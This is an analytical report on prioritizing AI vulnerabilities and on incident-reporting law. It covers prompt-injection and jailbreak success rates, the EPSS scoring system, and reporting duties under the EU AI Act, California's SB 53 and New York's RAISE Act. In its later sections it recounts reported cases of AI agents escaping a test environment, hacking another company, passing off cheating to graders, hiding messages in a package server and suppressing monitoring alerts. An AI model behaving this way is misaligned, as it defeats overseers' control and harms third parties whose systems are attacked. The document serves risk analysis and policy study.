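CISA's new rules, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, set the order in which US federal agencies must fix flaws. ExecutiveGov (2026) lists the four criteria: whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attacker would gain. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to fix the flaw. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply with the directive. Providers that sell cloud services to the government through the FedRAMP approval program must adopt matching rules by the same date, according to FedRAMP (2026).

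Many organizations fall far short of this standard. Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's annual report on data breaches, notes that organizations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the year before, when they fixed 38 percent.

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of what faster patching could achieve. If a patch were available on the day of the CVE record and a company always installed it 31 days later, the company would be ahead of the first known attack for 61 percent of the flaws on the list. Patching on the first day could raise that to 77 percent at best, because attacks on the other 23 percent had started by publication day.

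Most companies' chances are better than this suggests, because the first known attack is usually on somebody else. But a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The new directive therefore requires agencies, in some cases, to check for break-ins that happened before they installed the patch.

Three days would mean little for a hosted AI assistant, because the customer can't install the fix. Microsoft took months to fix EchoLeak and Reprompt, and no attack is known from either period. Customers were relying on nobody else finding the flaws before Microsoft fixed them, and most of them didn't know the flaws existed.

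## Can a test result predict which findings will lead to harm?

Test results can predict which findings will lead to harm, but only to a limited extent. A test measures how often an attack works under the tester's conditions. Harm also depends on who can reach the system, whether they attack it, and what they can do if they succeed. Security teams have a public forecast of which ordinary software flaws attackers will try to use, but no comparable forecast seems to exist for prompt injections or jailbreaks.

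### How a test differs from real use

| Condition | The test overstates the risk if | The test understates the risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Testers switch off filters that customers have | Customers switch off protections that the testers left on |
| Skill and budget | Experts spend weeks perfecting an attack that few criminals would pay for | Testers replay old attacks, while real attackers write new ones |
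| Access | Testers can study the exact system they are attacking | Real attackers can practice on a public copy, or work for the victim |
| Attempts | Testers get hundreds of tries, when a real defender would notice the first few | Testers try once, while a real attacker emails thousands of people |
| Value within reach | The test agent can spend money, which few real ones can | The test mailbox is empty, while a real one contains passwords |

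Safeguards can greatly change a test result. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes attacks by professional red-teamers on models using a web browser. Against the older Opus 4.8, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.08 percent with the strongest set. Customers who don't turn on that set still get some of the protections, so their risk is probably in between.

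A safeguard against one danger may make another worse. In July, injected instructions succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56 percent of attempts on a programming test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives 2.68 percent for the same model on what appears to be the same test. The attacker probably hadn't improved, because Sonnet 5's result stayed at about 0.3 percent. In September, however, filters for hacking and biology requests could pass some of Opus 5's work to Opus 4.8, which had done much worse in July. That would account for the increase, though Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation and found no such effect on a different benchmark.

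Replaying old attacks can rank models in the wrong order of safety. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that browse the web, tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked on 0.49 percent of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 2.05 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe. When the attacker could revise each injection in up to 64 attempts, it succeeded on 65 percent of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 31 percent against Sonnet 5.

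Testers also have to decide what counts as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated harmful requests without changing them. The success rate was 100 percent when software only checked for phrases that signal a refusal, a method that can count a rambling, useless answer as a success. The rate fell to 50 percent when another model judged the answers, and to 42 percent when people reviewed them informally.

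### What repeated attempts do

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 99 percent after 500. A model that resists 99 attacks in 100 could therefore be almost certain to fail at least once against an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts.

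But the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones usually aren't. Suppose two email assistants each obey 1 percent of hidden instructions in a test. The first has a 1 percent chance of obeying any email each time it reads it. The second always obeys the same 1 percent of emails and never obeys the rest. An attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 500 times will almost certainly fool the first assistant, but has only a 1 percent chance of fooling the second.

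Published results suggest that models fall between these extremes. The table compares the formula with four sets of measurements. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6. The other two rows come from Anthropic's July and September cards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
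|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |

The formula overestimates the attack success rate in every row, and the error is largest when there are many attempts. The newer Fable 5.1 did better than any model in the table, with attacks succeeding 0.1 percent of the time in one attempt, 0.7 percent within ten and 1.0 percent within 15. However, the attacks came from competitions in which people had targeted other models, and Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse against attacks written for them.

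Fable 5.1 did much worse on the programming test, which used an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios. The attacker got 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded in 9.26 percent of all attempts. In nine of the 40 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, which would have had less than one chance in 200 million of happening in any given scenario if every attempt had had a 9.26 percent chance of success. With an extra safeguard that looks for injected instructions, the attacker succeeded in 2.05 percent of attempts and failed every time in 22 scenarios.

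Some scenarios are harder to attack than others, which is probably the main reason the formula predicts too many successes. Repeating the same text also helps an attacker less than varying it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated a 99.6 percent chance that a small open model would obey an injected instruction at least once in ten attempts if the attacker used different prompts, and a 93.6 percent chance if the attacker kept resending one. The formula worked fairly well for that model because it was so easy to attack.

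An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. On BrowseSafe++, 0.49 percent of the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5, which would imply a 27 percent success rate after 64 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 65 percent. The formula can also overestimate the success rate. For Sonnet 5, it gives 73 percent, but the measured figure was 31 percent.

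Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its system, and that defenders are more likely to detect repeated attempts. This is a fair objection to 200-attempt tests, but it doesn't apply to every attacker. The Cline attacker could study a public project and copy an injection that Khan had already tested. An attacker can also send one email to each of a thousand companies, so that each company sees only one attempt.

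### From a successful attack to an incident

A success rate is only one of four probabilities that determine the risk of an incident:

- **Exposure:** the system can receive something that an attacker controls.
- **Attempt:** someone attacks it, given that it is exposed.
- **Success:** the attack works, given that someone tries.
- **Consequence:** someone outside the test suffers harm, given that the attack works.

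The probability of an incident is the product of the probabilities of exposure, an attempt, success and a harmful consequence. Most red-team tests estimate only the success rate, because the testers supply the exposure and the attempt themselves and replace the consequence with something harmless.

Suppose researchers report two weaknesses. Hidden text on a web page makes a recipe assistant recommend the wrong brand of flour 90 percent of the time, and hidden text in an invoice makes a payment agent send money to a stranger 2 percent of the time. The figures below are invented and cover one business over one year.

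| | Recipe assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 50% | 60% |
| Attempt, if exposed | 2% | 30% |
| Success, if attempted | 90% | 2% |
| Consequence, if successful | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of an incident | 0.009% | 0.18% |

The payment agent is 20 times as likely to cause an incident, even though the attack on it is 45 times less likely to work. Its incidents would also cost more. If attackers send each business ten different invoices instead of one, the chance of success rises from 2 percent to 18 percent under the repeated-attempts formula, and the chance of an incident rises to about 1.6 percent.

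These probabilities affect one another. A payment agent attracts more attackers because it can pay them, and publishing a reliable attack encourages people to try it. A business can also change its agent's exposure overnight by connecting it to a shared mailbox, which changes the risk even though the researchers' success rate stays the same.

A single success rate can also combine attacks with very different consequences. On BrowseSafe++, the adaptive attacker got Sonnet 5 to give a manipulated answer in 41 percent of the tasks with that goal, but to change something in an application in only 8 percent of the tasks that required such a change. The second rate matters more to a company whose agent can place orders.

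### How often attackers use a known software flaw

Attackers are not known to have used most published software flaws (CVEs). Root Evidence, a security company, looked at 253,912 CVEs from 2018 to July 2026 and found confirmed exploitation of 3,769, or 1.5 percent. Empirical Security (2026) puts the share at about 1 in 40. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) found a higher share, 6.4 percent (12,243 of 192,035), probably because they counted every attempt that security sensors recorded, including attempts on machines that didn't have the flaw.

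Garrity compares the number of flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws with the number of CVEs published in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, mainly because researchers published many more flaws. Attackers may still exploit some of these flaws later.

So a test that proves a flaw is real, and even severe, says little about whether anyone will use it. Jacobs and colleagues helped develop the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to estimate that chance for each flaw. The 2023 version works as follows:

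1. Sensors around the world record which CVEs attackers try to exploit each day.
2. Software collects 1,477 facts about every flaw, such as its age, the product's maker, whether exploit code is public and how often people mention it on Twitter.
3. A machine-learning model finds combinations of these facts that tend to precede attacks. It does this with a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
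4. The model gives each flaw a probability that the sensors will record an attempt in the next 30 days. It updates the scores daily.

In a test on attacks from December 2022, a company that fixed every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more would have covered 82 percent of the flaws that attackers tried to use, but would have had to fix 58 percent of all published flaws. With EPSS, it could have reached the same coverage by fixing 7.3 percent. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. The previous version scored 0.514, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

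A company can combine the scores because they are probabilities. If it has ten unpatched flaws, each with a 2 percent chance of being attacked, the repeated-attempts formula gives an 18 percent chance that attackers will try at least one, assuming the attacks are independent. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) does the same calculation for whole categories of flaws.

EPSS still misses a lot. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and found that fewer than 20 percent had ever scored above 0.5 before CISA listed them. That threshold is rather harsh, since Jacobs and colleagues reached their 82 percent coverage by fixing everything that scored above 0.088. More seriously, 22 percent had no score at all before the first known exploitation. EPSS can't warn about a flaw that attackers discover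 before the public does.

EPSS also estimates only the chance that someone, somewhere in the world, will attempt an attack. A company still has to work out whether it is exposed, whether the attack would succeed and what it would lose.

### Is there anything comparable for AI findings?

EPSS covers ordinary flaws in AI products, such as those in Langflow, because they have CVE numbers. It should also have a score for EchoLeak, but the sensors that supply its data mostly detect network attacks by matching fixed patterns. They would probably miss an attack written as a polite email to Copilot. Most jailbreaks have no CVE number, so EPSS can't score them.

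Building an equivalent for prompt injection would be hard. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million observations of attempted exploitation to learn from, while the best-documented prompt injection cases number about 25. Forecasters would also have to judge which findings are similar enough that the outcome of one helps predict the outcome of another. Pustozerova and colleagues say it is an open question how to tell whether an AI vulnerability generalizes beyond the case in which someone found it.

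In the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues, 1.8 percent of the records that began as a demonstration or a report to a vendor involved realized harm. This may be the closest available figure to a base rate. Its similarity to the share of software flaws that attackers use is probably a coincidence, since the registry counts harm rather than attempts and includes only published findings.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding software flaws with AI, gives a different kind of base rate. Garrity reports that Anthropic announced 23,019 findings, of which 126 had become published CVEs by mid-2026, and that attackers had used one of those 126. That rate is a little below the usual one for software. Dividing by all 23,019 findings would be misleading because attackers couldn't read about most of them.

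### Would attackers choose something cheaper?

An attack can work well in a laboratory and still be a poor choice for a criminal. Drawing on three industry case studies and a review of recent research, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. The gradients in the title are internal calculations that show how to alter an input so that a model gets it wrong. The paper urges researchers to take attackers' costs into account.

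Other work supports this. Pustozerova and colleagues based their similar conclusion about phishing and stolen passwords on that paper and on Grosse and colleagues' *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that others wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants. As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that no concrete evidence existed of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions.

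This is a good argument against worrying much about attacks that need a specialist and inside knowledge of the model. It is a much weaker argument against worrying about prompt injection, because anyone can write an instruction in plain English and email it. If attackers prefer simple tactics, they should be willing to use this one once agents have something worth stealing.

Automation also makes attacks that used to need an expert easier to carry out. In a June study of jailbreaks, AI4I (2026) had one model rewrite its prompts whenever the target refused. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from these attacks, usually within one or two rewrites. Agents also increase what an attacker could gain.

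AI4I adds that even a low success rate means a steady stream of harmful answers when a model has millions of conversations a day, but this is true only if enough of those conversations are attacks. If a jailbreak works 1 percent of the time and a model has a million conversations a day, there would be about 10,000 successes a day if every conversation included an attempt, but only about one if 100 did.

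The cheaper-methods argument described attackers well in 2022, but it depends on prices that are changing.

### How much does "no known attack" prove?

Companies often say they know of no attack that used a particular flaw. This is less reassuring if they were unlikely to notice such an attack.

If each attack independently has a 5 percent chance of being noticed, the chance that 20 attacks all go unnoticed is 0.95^20, or 36 percent. It takes 59 attacks to bring that below 5 percent. If the chance of being noticed were 50 percent, it would take five.

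The fact that nobody has noticed an attack is still some evidence that there have been none. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that there have been no attacks or 20, and that each attack has a 5 percent chance of being noticed. If nobody has noticed any, she should lower the probability of 20 attacks from 50 percent to 26 percent, which is a real change but far too small to rule them out.

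Real detection rates can be very low. Neither of the organizations that Anthropic first contacted had noticed Claude's break-ins. Jacobs and colleagues concede that their sensors miss any attack that has no detection rule. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, addresses the same kind of uncertainty by proposing to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw, rather than relying on a list of confirmed cases.

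Discoveries aren't independent either. After one company finds an attack, others know what to look for, so several cases can be reported at once after a long period with none. Anthropic found its own break-ins after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search.

A statement that nobody has attacked a product is therefore much more credible if the company searched for attacks and explains how. Microsoft was well placed to look for attacks that used EchoLeak because it ran the whole service. When an injection is hidden in a customer's private documents, the company that made the model may have no records to search, and the customer may not know to look.

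## Which events must be reported by law?

Companies rarely have a legal duty to report a red-team finding. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York mostly require a report only after serious harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, California officials said the event didn't meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI law. The state's attorney general later sued OpenAI under older laws that weren't written for AI.

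Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these AI laws defines "incident" on its own. Each defines a narrower term, such as "serious incident" in the EU or "critical safety incident" in California, and companies have to report only events that meet that definition.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a serious incident in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

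- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, except that most of the harms must be serious. The Act's text sets no minimum severity for breaches of fundamental-rights law.

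The duty to report comes from the AI Act's *Article 73*. It falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. A provider is the organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, within these limits:

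- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

Each deadline runs from when the provider or, in some cases, the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident. The deadlines are maximums, and a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The first report can be incomplete.

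The provider must also investigate, but until it tells the authorities, its investigators may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that discovers a prompt injection attack will usually want to change the system immediately, so it may need to send its first report well before the deadline.

Neither a near miss nor a red-team finding counts as a serious incident. If a researcher shows that hidden text in a CV can make a hiring tool reject every other applicant, the provider doesn't have to report the flaw under Article 73. It would have to if an applicant exploited the flaw and the tool illegally discriminated against others as a result. If a company tests a high-risk system on real people before selling it and the test causes a serious incident, the Act requires the company to report that too.

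The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on these requirements by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date, then released a draft and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have been published.

According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior as examples of an incident or malfunction. These must be reported only if they lead to one of the listed harms. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives early detection of risks as one of Article 73's aims, but a duty that begins only after someone has been seriously harmed can serve that aim only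 by preventing further cases.

### What the 2026 amendment left in force

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products the EU already regulates, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028. The article warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause.

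It is less clear whether the duty to report incidents already applies. Pustozerova and colleagues say Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the requirements for high-risk systems take effect later. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in a tracker of technology law, lists the monitoring requirement for high-risk systems as in force "with grace period". Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027, though a cautious provider would report a death anyway.

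Under the amendment, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it now generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, rather than to a national authority. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises these companies to change their notification procedures.

The law firm CMS notes that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. These rules matter more for the cases in the earlier sections, because most of those cases involved models like Claude and GPT rather than hiring tools.

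### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible fixes, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline as "without undue delay", which doesn't specify a number of days. The Commission has published a template for these reports.

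The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that choose to sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Commitment 9 of the Code's safety chapter sets the same reporting deadlines as Article 73 for disrupted infrastructure (2 days), deaths (10 days) and other serious harm (15 days). It adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and cases in which a model copies out its own weights. Until an incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks.

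The Code mentions near misses in only one place. It says a report on a serious incident should describe any patterns the company's monitoring has found that probably relate to the incident, and it gives data on near misses as an example. Suppose a chatbot's advice contributes to a death, and the company had already noticed 40 conversations in which the chatbot almost gave the same advice. The report should include those 40 conversations, but the company wouldn't have had to report any of them if nobody had died.

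### Exploited software flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission, whether or not the attack caused serious harm.

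The deadlines are much shorter than the AI Act's. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Reports go through a single online platform to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

This duty excludes red-team findings, because the tester isn't malicious and normally has permission. The law's preamble says the duty doesn't cover flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. Microsoft therefore wouldn't have to report EchoLeak if Aim Security discovered it today. If a criminal then used the flaw to steal one company's email, Microsoft might have to report it within 24 hours.

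Whether the Cyber Resilience Act would apply depends on how the product works. The Act covers online processing that a product needs to function, but generally not stand-alone online services. An assistant built into an email program on the user's computer is more likely to be covered than a chatbot on a website.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, including some that were only capable of introducing or running malicious code. This comes closer to a duty to report near misses. The Amazon Q case would probably qualify if it happened now, because a hacker got destructive instructions into software that Amazon distributed to its customers, even though a syntax error stopped them from working. The final report on severe incidents is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

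### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The reporting duty has no revenue threshold, although companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

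1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

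The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

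Only deception can make an event reportable before anyone has been hurt. Suppose an agent doing routine work inside an AI company edits its own activity logs so that engineers won't notice it copying files. The company might have to report that if the episode also showed a greater risk of catastrophe. It wouldn't have to report the same behavior as a critical safety incident if its red team had set up the situation to see whether the agent would edit the logs.

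The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceives its developer during a test of its programming ability could still trigger a report.

Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model.

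The public can also file reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public. All the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

Red-team findings can also reach the state through regular risk summaries. About every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. A dangerous test result could appear in either document, but the law requires only summaries.

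The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies another gap. Companies don't have to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, although the law protects certain employees who report one. Outside evaluators don't get this protection, even though they may be the first to find the danger.

### New York's RAISE Act

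New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in 2026. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the amended law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. A near miss or a red-team finding therefore counts only if it meets the deception test. Frontier developers must report much sooner than in California, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. The state has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

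Before the amendments, the RAISE Act's definition was broader in one respect. It covered a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm, even if nobody was hurt.

Illinois has since passed a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. California's choices about what counts as an incident therefore affect other states too.

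### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Hundreds of agents escaped their test environment, attacked another company and took private data, which looks like exactly the kind of event the law was meant to cover. The law's definition of a reportable incident shows why this one didn't qualify.

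| Kind of critical safety incident | What fits | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | The agents gained unauthorized access to computers and took private files | No known theft of a frontier model's weights, and no death or injury |
| Catastrophic risk materializing | The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control | No deaths, and no known damage near $1 billion |
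| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | No death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | The agents got around OpenAI's controls, in a test designed to elicit hacking rather than deception | Whether they deceived OpenAI, and whether the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk |

The first three kinds clearly don't apply. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could contribute to the $1 billion, but nobody has suggested a loss that large. Ordinary property damage isn't enough under the law's text, though news coverage can make the law sound broader. For example, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the general trigger for a report as unauthorized access or loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages".

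The fourth kind is harder to judge. Many of the agents tried to deceive the software that scored the test by passing off cheating as legitimate work, but it's debatable whether that software is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". Using a package server to exchange secret messages is a better example of getting around controls, though an agent can exploit an unguarded route without deceiving anyone.

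The final requirement is even harder to apply because the law doesn't specify how an event demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A successful attack on a well-defended company arguably does. A counterargument is that OpenAI was testing its models because it already knew they could hack. The state's reading is reasonable, but the text allows others.

A later discovery may fit the law better. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If any agent did this through deception, outside a test designed to elicit it, OpenAI may have had to file a report. Those reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

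The EU's rules lead to a similar result for different reasons. Article 73 didn't apply to the break-in, because the agents weren't high-risk systems and its reporting duty began on 2 August at the earliest, three weeks after the attack. Article 55 was already in force, but the AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI had never planned to release the main model. OpenAI's duties are less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, because it was a flagship product that month.

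Even if Article 55 applied, the break-in would have to be reported only if it were a serious incident. No one was injured, and Hugging Face rebuilt its servers, so any disruption was reversible. The strongest argument for calling it serious would be that the agents copied personal data of people in the EU, where data protection is a fundamental right. The cost of rebuilding might also count as serious harm to property. The Code of Practice fits the case best, because it mentions cyberattacks and gives companies 5 days to report them.

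Even a clear duty to report wouldn't have produced a quick report. Under all these laws, the time limit starts when the company learns of the event or concludes that it happened, so a company that monitors its models poorly has longer after an event to report it. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so a 15-day limit would have expired more than seven months after the break-in.

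Poor records can also prevent a report. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, and warn that this may be too short a time to recognize an attack that builds slowly. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no record of an incident like Anthropic's by the time anyone investigated.

### Proposals to widen the duty

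Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first wrote a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any autonomous model behavior or critical failure of their controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have had a good chance of qualifying. Pho reports that Wiener considers choosing the narrower law a mistake.

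OpenAI also asked for a stronger law after the break-in. On 21 August 2026, it posted on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI wants the law to make companies watch for dangerous behavior, such as hacking or reading confidential data, while training and testing a new model. The company also wants stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

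An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find the new requirements harder to afford. That may be true, but the proposal would address what went wrong in July, when OpenAI wasn't applying its best monitoring to its tests. It would do less to inform the public. Better monitoring would help a company discover a break-in sooner, but the company still might not have to tell the state unless California also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

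Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review doesn't cover "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have to take up the gap in that definition on its own initiative. Singer and colleagues say California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

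Congress has considered going further with a bill called the FRONTIER Act, which hasn't become law. The July 2026 version, as described in the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, would have given companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal. Three of the bill's four triggers for reporting didn't require any harm.

### The subpoenas and the lawsuit

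State attorneys general didn't need a reporting law to seek information. On 3 August 2026, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding information from OpenAI about the hack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. California also issued one, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

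California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other concerns public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers or obstructs the public, such as polluting a river.

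The deception claim is that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight when it didn't. The nuisance claim is that its testing puts anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer at risk. Neither claim requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

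The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. The complaint's introduction doesn't explain how serious each of the 80 cases was, and some may have been trivial. But if the figure is right, it shows how much can happen below SB 53's threshold. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, or fits one of the other three kinds of incident.

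Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

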